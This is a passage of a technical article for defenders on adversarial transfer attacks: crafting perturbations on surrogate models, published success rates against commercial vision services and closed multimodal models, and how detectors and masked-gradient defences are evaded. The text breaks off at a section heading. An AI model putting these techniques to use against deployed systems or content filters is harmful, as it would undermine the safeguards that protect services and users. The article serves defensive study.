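# Using knowledge of adversarial transfer to defend deployed models against black-box attacks

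## How a model can be attacked through a copy of it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change is called a perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a classifier correctly labels a picture "panda" but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell apart from the first.

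A perturbation computed on one model often fools another, including one whose parameters the attacker has never seen. Because of this effect, called transfer, keeping the parameters of a model offered as a service secret does not by itself keep attackers out. The attacker finds or trains a surrogate, a model open to full inspection, crafts an adversarial example on it, and sends that example to the deployed model, called the target. Defenders can use the same knowledge, since a defence has to disrupt whatever makes a perturbation transfer.

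Attackers in this literature work within a budget, ε, the largest change allowed. For images, it usually applies to each pixel separately on the 0–255 brightness scale, so a budget of 4/255 lets every pixel become up to 4 levels lighter or darker. The budget is a convention. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use it as a standard measure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and note that resisting such changes is not the end goal of security.

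### A small example

A toy classifier for 100-pixel images multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the products to get a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The surrogate and the target are both classifiers of this kind, but they were trained on different photographs, and their weights have the same sign on only 80 of the 100 pixels. Both give one picture of a cat a score of +150.

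An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 levels reads the surrogate's weights, darkens every pixel with weight +1 by 4 levels and lightens every pixel with weight −1 by 4 levels. The surrogate's score falls by 4 × 100 = 400, to −250. On the target, 80 of the changes lower the score and 20 raise it, so it falls by 4 × (80 − 20) = 240, to −90. The target now outputs "dog" too, although the attacker never saw its weights. If the two models' weights agreed on only 50 pixels, the changes would cancel out on the target; the attack works only if they agree on at least 69. Changing each pixel by 4 levels in a random direction would typically move the score by about 40, too little to change the output.

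*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this kind of arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has *n* inputs and its weights have average size *m*, changing each input by ε can shift the score by ε*mn*, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny. On a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

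### Computing the perturbation

With a linear model the attacker can read the best perturbation off the weights. A neural network has no single weight per pixel, so the attacker computes the input gradient: the direction in which a small change to the input most quickly raises the model's loss, a number that measures its error on the correct label. This direction shifts as the image changes, which is why strong attacks take many small steps and recompute it each time. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

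$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* the correct label, θ the parameters of the model the attacker can inspect, *L* the loss, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down. The projection Π limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most ε. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same attack with one step of size ε.

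Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is empirical, and they did not rule out isolated points with higher loss that PGD misses.

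The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead. Targeted attacks transfer much less readily. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they crafted untargeted examples on one network, each of the others misclassified between 61% and 95% of them, a share called the transfer success rate. With targeted examples, the other networks gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. Crafting targeted examples on four networks at once raised that rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. However, the perturbations were large,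 at about 23 brightness levels per pixel for a single surrogate and about 30 for the targeted attacks on four, compared with 4 in the toy example.

An attacker's method depends on their access to the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can run PGD on it directly. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many inputs and uses its outputs to work out the perturbation. A transfer attack needs neither the parameters nor many queries, because the attacker crafts the examples on the surrogate, but it is less certain to work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

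### From curiosity to attack, 2013–2016

Attacks of this general kind are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described adversarial examples in deep networks and noticed that they transferred from one network to another. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, trained networks on each half, and crafted the smallest perturbations that would fool one of the networks. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, got only 5.9% of these examples wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when they enlarged the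 perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. The transfer rate of perturbations that only just fool the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to how often slightly larger ones will fool the target.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained by the usual methods on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so their weights agree much as they do in the toy example. To test this, they compared the models' wrong answers. When a deep network and a simple linear-type classifier both erred on an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly non-linear model. They took this to explain a good part of transfer, but not all of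 it.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used adversarial transfer to attack models they could not inspect. They started with 150 images of digits, asked the target for labels, trained a surrogate on the answers, generated new images in the directions where the surrogate's output was most sensitive, and repeated this for six rounds. The surrogate was only 81% accurate on digits, against about 95% for the target, a model hosted by the company MetaMind, but the target still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. When they started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was 67% accurate and the target misclassified 78.72% of the examples. With 800 queries to each model, the same approach caused a model hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96.19% of adversarial examples and one hosted by Google to misclassify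 88.94%.

These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers trained the hosted models themselves, by uploading MNIST to the companies' services, and allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77 levels out of 255. Digits stay legible after changes that large because their pixels are nearly all black or white, but the same changes do more damage to photographs. The attack also combined queries with transfer. However, it worked across many kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples carry over between models built by quite different techniques, and that surrogates could imitate decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, as well as neural networks.

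Later that year, Liu and colleagues attacked a model without first querying it to train a copy. They crafted targeted adversarial examples on public ImageNet networks and sent them to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its model or training data. They judged Clarifai's labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the examples crafted on one network and 76% of those crafted on four.

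### Why a perturbation carries over

The toy example already contains most of the analysis that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out. Let $\nabla\ell$ be the target's input gradient and $\nabla\hat\ell$ the surrogate's. Suppose the budget ε now limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and not each pixel. The attacker's best move on the surrogate is to spend the whole budget along its gradient, $\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\nabla\hat\ell/\|\nabla\hat\ell\|$. If the target's loss is close to a straight line over that short distance, it rises by

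$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; \hat\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell \;=\; \varepsilon \cdot \underbrace{\|\nabla\ell\|}_{S} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\,\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|}}_{R}$$

*S* is the size of the target's input gradient, or its sensitivity. *R* is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so *R* is 1 and the damage is ε*S*. *R* is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that the transferred attack does. In the toy example, 100 changes of 4 levels have an overall length of 40, *S* is 10, and *R* is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The product of the three is 240, which equals the fall in the target's score.

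Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, *V*, which is not in the formula. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh data from the same source. If *V* is high, PGD tends to climb bumps in the loss that are specific to one training run, and that part of the perturbation has no effect on the target.

The experiments covered two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. Each type of classifier had a complex version and a simpler, more regularised one (regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model smooth). In the digit experiment, the target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. Within each type, the simpler targets had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Simpler surrogates produced examples that transferred better, even when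 trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. The cosine *R* correlated with how much of the white-box error a transfer attack reproduced.

Of the three quantities, the defender has the most control over *S*, which regularisation lowers at some risk to accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker controls *V*. *R* depends on both models, so the defender can influence it through training but cannot measure it against a surrogate they have not seen. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that eight pairs of small digit classifiers trained to have parallel gradients had a median transfer rate of about 92%, compared with about 17% for eight pairs trained to have perpendicular gradients.

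It is less clear how well this applies to large models. Demontis and colleagues worked with small classifiers and two-class problems, and *S* is only comparable between models of the same type. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other, yet untargeted examples transferred well between those networks, and far better than random noise did. The most likely explanation is that the formula holds for small perturbations and theirs were large. They also plotted the boundaries where each network stops giving the correct label, and these lined up closely in the slice they examined. Gradient alignment at the original image probably predicts transfer well when the perturbation budget is small and less well when it is large.

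### Why hiding the gradient does not help

An attack computed on a surrogate can still work when the target gives attackers no gradient to follow. Suppose the owner of the toy target makes it output only the word "cat" or "dog", with no score. A tiny change to any one pixel now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and PGD run directly on that output stalls at the first step. But the picture perturbed on the surrogate still lowers the underlying sum by 240, and the target still outputs "dog".

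Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless or misleading to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist close by. *S* looks tiny at the original image, but the loss is now far from linear, so a small *S* guarantees nothing about the loss a little further away. The surrogate has ordinary gradients, which the attacker can follow to the same adversarial examples.

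The pattern appears in real defences, including some versions of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on perturbations of 0.15 and attacked it with perturbations of 0.3. One-step examples crafted on the model itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for examples crafted on a surrogate. When they trained the classifier at 0.3 instead, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, so it resisted the surrogate's examples as well as its own.

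Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing at ImageNet scale in Inception v3, a standard image classifier, after adversarial training on one-step attacks. The model's error rate was 22.0% on unaltered images, 26.6% on one-step examples crafted on the model itself, and 36.3% on examples crafted on a different, undefended network. It rose to 64.8% when they took a small random step before computing the model's gradient, to get out of the distorted region around each image. Training had left most of the model's weaknesses in place but made its gradients less useful for finding them.

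Masked gradients were common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, using operations with no usable derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

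They also list warning signs, one of which concerns transfer. An attacker who has the target's parameters can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack. If the transfer attack does more, the white-box attack is failing and its result is poor evidence of how strong the defence is. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, follows the expected order, with 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

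## Deciding which attacker the defence must stop

Mądry and colleagues measured 46% accuracy against an attacker who has the model's parameters and 64% for the same model against an attacker who does not. Neither figure alone describes the model's robustness, so a defender has to pick an attacker before comparing defences. A threat model records that choice by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attack requires.

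### Writing the threat model

The formal core is short. In the version that Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use, the attacker starts from an input *x* with correct label *y* and looks for an $x_{adv}$ such that

$$\|x_{adv}-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{adv}) \neq y$$

Here *f* is the target, and *p* determines how the change is measured. With *p* = ∞, the limit applies to each pixel separately, and with *p* = 2, it applies to the overall length of the perturbation. Only the example the attacker finally uses has to stay within the limit. While searching for it, they may send the target any input.

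These two conditions leave out most of what decides whether an attack is worth trying. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that a threat model should describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy for the whole system, because the model is only one component. One of their cases is spam detection at Facebook, which works in layers. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer. The verdict is also delayed, which makes it harder to learn from.

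Suppose a photo-sharing site uses a classifier to block banned pictures. Its threat model might describe an attacker who wants a banned picture to appear on the site and will accept any wrong label that lets it through. They have public image classifiers but not the site's code, data or weights. They will change each pixel by at most 8 levels so that the picture stays worth looking at. They can open accounts for free, upload 50 pictures a day from each, and see only whether a picture appears. Each of these details affects the choice of defence. For example, free accounts undermine any measure that counts queries per account.

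An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each adversarial example independently fools the target with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is $1-(1-q)^k$. With *q* at 7%, ten attempts give 52%. The true figure will be lower because real attempts are not independent: if one perturbation of a picture fails, similar ones probably will too. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection to a site that lets people try again without penalty.

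### What the attacker may hold

The table lists what an attacker may have, roughly from least to most, though an attacker can easily have similar data without the training code.

| The attacker holds | Cost to the attacker | What the defender can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A public model for the same task | A download and some computing | Nothing, unless the defender published the model |
| The public pretrained base that the target builds on | A download, and a guess at which base it is | The name of the base |
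| The training code | Nothing if it is open, plus the computing to train with it | The code, or one secret step in it |
| Data similar to the target's | A public dataset, or the work of collecting one | Its own data, but not data like it |
| A copy trained on the target's answers | Hundreds or thousands of queries, plus training | Scores, and answers beyond a set number |
| The weights | A break-in, or nothing if the product ships with them | The weights |

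The attack in the first row takes little compute. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports crafting targeted examples on a public classifier in about 1.5 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. PubDef, a defence trained on perturbations made from public models, is designed for this kind of attacker.

A shared base is a concern mainly for multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in words. Many of them process images with a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions, and they may inherit its weaknesses. Companies rarely disclose which encoder they use, but this secrecy helps only if the public encoders behave differently from the hidden one.

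An attacker who has the training code can train models that differ from the target only in their random starting weights and their sample of the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how Google faced this situation with Gmail's file-type classifier because it had also released an open version.

Attackers can succeed without the training data, so hiding it protects less than one might expect. Liu, Peng and colleagues compared their method, which uses no data beyond the picture under attack, with an earlier one that first retrains the surrogate on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. On three commercial services, their method succeeded 69.6% of the time and the earlier one 68.3%. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the data.

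An attacker who has the model's weights is a white-box attacker and does not need transfer. A defence that only disrupts transfer is therefore the wrong choice for a model that runs on customers' own devices, unless something stops attackers from reading the weights there.

### How exposed deployed services have proved

In the first large study of commercial services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They combined surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to 200 photographs, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples for object recognition and as many for guessing a person's gender. For objects, averaged over the settings with one common family of surrogate, Google's service failed to return the correct label for 23.2% of the examples, Baidu's for 19.3%, Amazon's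 for 7.1% and Alibaba's for 6.4%. The services returned the surrogate's wrong label for between 2.9% and 10.0% of the examples. On the gender task, where Google offered no service, the averages ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

The services return lists of labels with confidence scores, and their labels do not match those of ImageNet, so the researchers decided by hand which labels counted as correct. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for the other two services. They warn against ranking the services by the results. Their count of successful attacks also includes any picture that a service would have got wrong unaltered. The averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, whom the researchers call inexperienced. Starting from a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet shifted the average by only about two percentage points, down for objects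 and up for gender.

Attackers who choose their method well do far better. Liu, Peng and colleagues sent 500 targeted examples to each of three services, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and got the label they wanted 69.6% of the time with one surrogate and 91.7% with several. Their criterion was lenient, because it counted any label in the returned list that matched the chosen one or a near equivalent, such as "sign" for "street sign". They checked unaltered pictures only at Baidu, where the same criterion gave 0%, so the perturbations caused the matches.

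Researchers have tried transfer attacks on closed multimodal models since at least 2023, when they tested Google's Bard. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another, again at 16/255. Their May 2026 results appear below with those for the image services.

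| Target | One surrogate | Several surrogates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 55.0% | 86.0% | Liu, Peng and colleagues |
| Microsoft Azure | 66.8% | 93.0% | Liu, Peng and colleagues |
| Baidu | 87.0% | 96.0% | Liu, Peng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 44.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 76.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 50.8% | Yuan and colleagues |

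Letting the multimodal models reason before they answered changed the success rates by less than three percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the picture, so later reasoning is based on faulty evidence.

By October the figures were higher. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) averaged 75.0% over six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the same budget and 1,000 image pairs per model. In August 2026 they ran the attack on five newer models and averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

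In both studies, the target model described the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble, and a second model, GPT-4o, scored how similar the two descriptions were. Both studies counted a score of about half the maximum as a success. Such a score is enough to show that the target model misidentified the subject, but not that an attacker can dictate a sentence or trigger a particular action. The budget is also four times that of the toy example.

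The rise since 2022 is not evidence that services have become weaker, because Mao and colleagues averaged over good and bad attacks, while the later studies each report one method built to transfer. Jia and colleagues also ran seven earlier methods on GPT-5.4, which succeeded between 0.1% and 39.0% of the time, against 67.2% for their own. A defender who had tested with any one of the seven would have underestimated the risk. All these attackers worked from public models and needed no practice queries, so they are the natural starting point for the threat model of a service that keeps its weights private.

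### Defences against query attacks

Many services already have some protection against attackers who probe them, but that doesn't count as protection against transfer. The toy classifier shows why the two problems differ. If the target returns its score, an attacker can brighten one pixel at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 queries, one for the original picture and one for each pixel, they know the sign of every weight.

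The simplest countermeasure is to return only the label. The attacker then has to find a picture close to the point where the label flips and test whether a small change to one pixel flips it. This takes a handful of extra queries in the toy case and many more on a real network. Attacks that work from labels alone do exist, so the countermeasure makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

Rate limits make query attacks harder still. Researchers commonly allow a query attack 10,000 queries per image. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 100 days to make that many, but 100 accounts could do it in one day. A rate limit's strength therefore depends on the checks on opening accounts. Query attacks may also be less efficient in practice than in research. Published studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found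 such attacks less effective against real cloud services and traced the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

A third measure is to add noise to the input. Suppose the toy target randomly shifts every pixel up or down by 4 levels before computing its score. The score then varies by about 40 between queries, which hides the shift of 4 that comes from changing one pixel by 4 levels. The attacker has to repeat each query about a hundred times to average the noise down to the size of that shift.

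*Counter-Samples* (2025) replaces random noise with a change to each input that is optimised to work against the attacker's aim, and the model answers using the changed input. Averaged over ten query attacks on ImageNet models, 74.7% of attempts failed, up from 13%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7%. The defender must run an optimisation for every query, including those from honest users.

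The fourth measure is to look for the attack in the query log, since a query attack consists of a long run of nearly identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea, using a neural network trained to recognise similar queries. *Blacklight* (2020) reduced the computation required by storing a short fingerprint of each input and rejecting new inputs whose fingerprints match the stored ones too closely. It often caught an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would have needed several thousand to succeed.

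Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, can still defeat stateful detectors. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted six common query attacks to these detectors, including Blacklight, and the attacks kept a high success rate even after the researchers modified the detectors in response.

The developers of three newer detectors reported that these adaptive attacks never succeeded against them. The first detector examines how each query differs from the one before, the second links similar queries into a graph, and the third, AdvQDet, compares a compact numerical description of each picture with those it has stored. Ali and colleagues tested all three. Against the first, a standard attack with no adaptation succeeded in 63.8% of attempts with a budget of about 2.5 levels per pixel, a type of limit that the detector's developers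 had not tried. At about 13 levels, the standard attack succeeded 32.5% of the time against the second detector and 4.5% against AdvQDet. An attack tailored to AdvQDet reached 39.0% at the same budget and 75.5% at about 23 levels, in both cases after repeated restarts. Restarts matter because a detector cannot store queries for ever, so an attacker who waits can start afresh each time it clears its memory. Randomly cropping the input before classification cut the 75.5% to 49.0%.

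Detectors also raise false alarms. On a set of German traffic signs, AdvQDet treated 91% of the pictures of a 30 km/h sign as repeats of a picture from another class, or 32% with a stricter threshold. When it flags a picture as a repeat, it returns the answer it gave for the earlier picture, so an honest user would get the wrong answer. A service whose users naturally send similar pictures needs to measure how often this happens before turning on such a detector.

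None of the four measures stops a one-shot transfer. The attacker searches on the surrogate and sends the target a single image, so they don't need the target's score, they stay under any rate limit, and there is no earlier query for a detector to compare with the new one. Adding noise also does little. The perturbed cat in the toy example has a score of −90, and random shifts of about 40 bring it back above zero only around once in a hundred tries. The 4.5% of examples that beat AdvQDet in the standard attack all did so on the first query. Ali and colleagues attribute these successes to the classifier, since no detector of repeated queries could have caught them. They add that nobody has systematically tested such detectors against transfer attacks.

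The measures are useful here only for limiting retries. Someone who sends twenty variants of the same picture, hoping one gets through, looks much like a query attacker. When retries are limited, the success rate per attempt is a better guide to the real risk.

### Copying the target through its answers

An attacker can also use queries to improve a transfer attack by training the surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. This should increase the alignment between the two models' gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call *R*, because the surrogate learns the target's own decisions, including its mistakes. Papernot and colleagues needed only labels, so returning only labels is a weak defence against copying. However, their targets were digit classifiers, and a modern service would be much harder to copy. Detecting similar queries may also be a weak defence, since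 an attacker can train the copy on varied, ordinary pictures.

*The best defense is a good offense* (2017) proposes a countermeasure for services that return scores. The defender alters the scores slightly, keeping the top label the same in the vast majority of cases, and chooses the alterations so that a model trained on them receives very large gradients. Training moves a model's parameters in proportion to the gradient, so the attacker's copy fails to converge, while ordinary users notice almost nothing. The method does not yet cover targets that give a plain yes or no, and an attacker who discards the scores and trains on the top label alone should be able to avoid it.

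The deployed model's answers help even an attacker who never trains a copy of it, because they show which adversarial examples worked. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who keeps a pool of examples that transfer well and reuses them. According to Liu, Peng and colleagues, many published transfer methods were tuned using feedback from the models under attack. They tuned their own method without such feedback, so it is more convenient than necessary for an attacker.

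A threat model should give two query counts, one for attacking the target directly and one for building or choosing the surrogate. It should also state how much computation the attacker can run on their own hardware. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) criticises evaluations that leave out local computation, because some attacks reach notably higher success rates when the comparison accounts for local running time.

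### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that many attackers work this way. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages and passed them to human analysts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that have been known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

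Their explanation is economic. An attacker takes the cheapest route that works, and a defender should deal with the likeliest threats first. Researchers have given defenders little help with this. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented "real-world" attacks and objects that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it. However, transfer attacks don't need the target's gradients or any queries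 to it. The paper's better argument is that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so many perturbations that work in theory correspond to no traffic anyone could send.

The evidence from the phishing detector is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only pages about which the detector was unsure. A successful adversarial example may well leave the detector confident and wrong, in which case no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues address whether real attackers compute gradients in their presentation, where they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

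Attacks have also become easier since then. In 2026 a targeted attack on a leading commercial model succeeds more often than not, and Jia and colleagues have published the code for theirs, so an attacker can now benefit from gradients without understanding them. Another reply, from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, is that an attacker who guesses at random and keeps whatever works is running much the same search as one who uses gradients, but with cruder guidance. If so, a defence tested against gradients should also hold against guessing, though the paper assumes this without testing it.

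The objection is most useful for setting priorities. If cropping a banned picture gets it past the photo-sharing site's filter, the site should fix that first, because nobody will bother with a surrogate while cropping works. Apruzzese and colleagues still see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, on the grounds that such attackers are more common.

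## Separating the parts of a perturbation that transfer

Some of the changes in a perturbation crafted on a surrogate exploit weaknesses that the target shares, and others exploit quirks of the surrogate alone. Only the shared weaknesses matter to a defender. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to separate the two kinds of change. A defender can also use the paper's measurements to estimate roughly how much keeping the training seed or the architecture secret helps.

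They write a perturbation δ as the sum of three components:

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{init}} + \delta_{\text{arch}} + \delta_{\text{data}}$$

The initialisation component exploits weaknesses specific to one training run, which result from its random starting weights and random batches of examples. The architecture component exploits weaknesses common to all networks of one design, and the data component exploits what networks of any design learn from the same data. If perturbations really do split this way, the initialisation component should fool only the model it came from, the architecture component should also fool retrained copies of that model, and the data component should fool nearly every model trained on the same data.

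In an earlier manuscript, Lei Wu, Zhanxing Zhu and two co-authors proposed a simpler version of the idea, in which a perturbation has one part specific to the initialisation and another that depends on the data, and the data-dependent part accounts for most of the transfer. Reviewers found this interesting but unsupported, which prompted He and colleagues to test it.

The toy classifiers illustrate such a split. The surrogate and the target agreed on the signs of 80 of their 100 weights. Suppose every classifier trained for this task learns the same signs for 60 pixels and random signs for the other 40, so that two classifiers agree on about half of those 40. The attacker's changes to the 60 pixels with shared signs lower both models' scores by 240. The changes to the other 40 lower the surrogate's score by another 160 but roughly cancel out on the target. On their own, those 40 changes would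 still fool the surrogate, lowering its score from +150 to −10, but would leave the target's score near +150.

### Averaging over retrained copies

An attacker cannot tell the shared pixels from the others with one surrogate, but can by averaging the weights of several retrained copies. The average stays at +1 or −1 on the 60 shared pixels and shrinks towards zero on the rest.

He and colleagues did the equivalent with neural networks. They trained ten copies of one design on the same data, $M_1$ to $M_{10}$, and crafted an ordinary perturbation δ on $M_1$. They then ran the same attack on the average of the other nine, and subtracted from δ whatever pointed in the direction of the result:

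$$\delta_{\text{shared}} \approx A\Big(x,\,y,\,\tfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} M_j\Big), \qquad \delta_{\text{init}} \approx \delta - \frac{\delta^{\top}\delta_{\text{shared}}}{\|\delta_{\text{shared}}\|^{2}}\,\delta_{\text{shared}}$$

*A* is the attack, *x* the image, *y* its correct label and *n* the number of copies, here ten. The fraction in the second formula, multiplied by $\delta_{\text{shared}}$, is the projection of δ onto the shared direction, and the rest of δ is at right angles to that direction. The shared part still contains both the architecture and data components.

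The experiment used the first 2,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and a ten-step attack with a budget of about 4 levels per pixel. It measured the share of images whose label each perturbation changed, both on the first model and on five more copies that were not used in the calculation.

| Perturbation | ResNet18, first model | ResNet18, unseen copies | DenseNet121, first model | DenseNet121, unseen copies |
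|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 49.8% |
| Shared part | 63.7% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Initialisation part | 60.2% | 20.3% | 64.9% | 29.6% |

On ResNet18 and DenseNet121, two common image classifier designs, the initialisation part worked nearly as well as the ordinary perturbation on the model it came from, but much worse on unseen copies. The shared part worked about equally well on all the models, including the first, which the attack had not used to compute it. Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 barely changed this pattern. The number of copies mattered more. With three ResNet18 models instead of ten, the shared part fooled unseen copies only 51.9% of the time and the initialisation part 29.2%, so the separation was less clean.

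### How much of the perturbation is shared

He and colleagues also rebuilt the ordinary ResNet18 perturbation from two vectors of length 1, one along each part. It took about 1.319 of the initialisation vector and 0.386 of the shared one. Because the two are at right angles, their squares add up to the squared length of the whole:

$$1.319^2 + 0.386^2 \approx 1.740 + 0.149 = 1.889, \qquad \frac{1.740}{1.889} \approx 92\%$$

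About 92% of the perturbation's squared length is therefore in the part that hardly transfers. Removing the other 8% shortens the perturbation by only 4%, but it cuts the success rate on unseen copies from 46.7% to 20.3%. A defender should be wary of judging an input filter by how much of a perturbation it removes, since a filter could remove nine-tenths and leave the tenth that transfers best.

The 8% is probably too low. An average over nine copies still carries some of their own quirks, which pull it away from the true shared direction. If *p* is the true shared fraction of the squared length, and the quirks of different copies are unrelated, the measured fraction after averaging *k* copies should be

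$$\frac{p^2}{p + (1-p)/k}$$

Setting this to 0.079 with *k* = 9 gives *p* ≈ 0.135, so the shared fraction is more likely 13% or 14%. The formula assumes that attacking the averaged model returns the average of nine separate perturbations, which is only approximately true.

Ordinary attacks thus use most of their perturbation budget on the surrogate's quirks, and a better-informed attacker can shift it to the part that transfers. He and colleagues recombined the two parts in different proportions and changed every pixel by the maximum allowed, so that the comparison was fair. With twice as much of the shared vector as of the initialisation vector, the mixture fooled the first model 68.5% of the time and an unseen copy 65.2%, compared with 69.8% and 51.0% for the ordinary perturbation. The attacker gains 14 points on the target and loses only 1.3 on the surrogate. A defence that holds against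 ordinary PGD examples from one surrogate has therefore been tested against a weak version of the threat.

### Separating architecture from data

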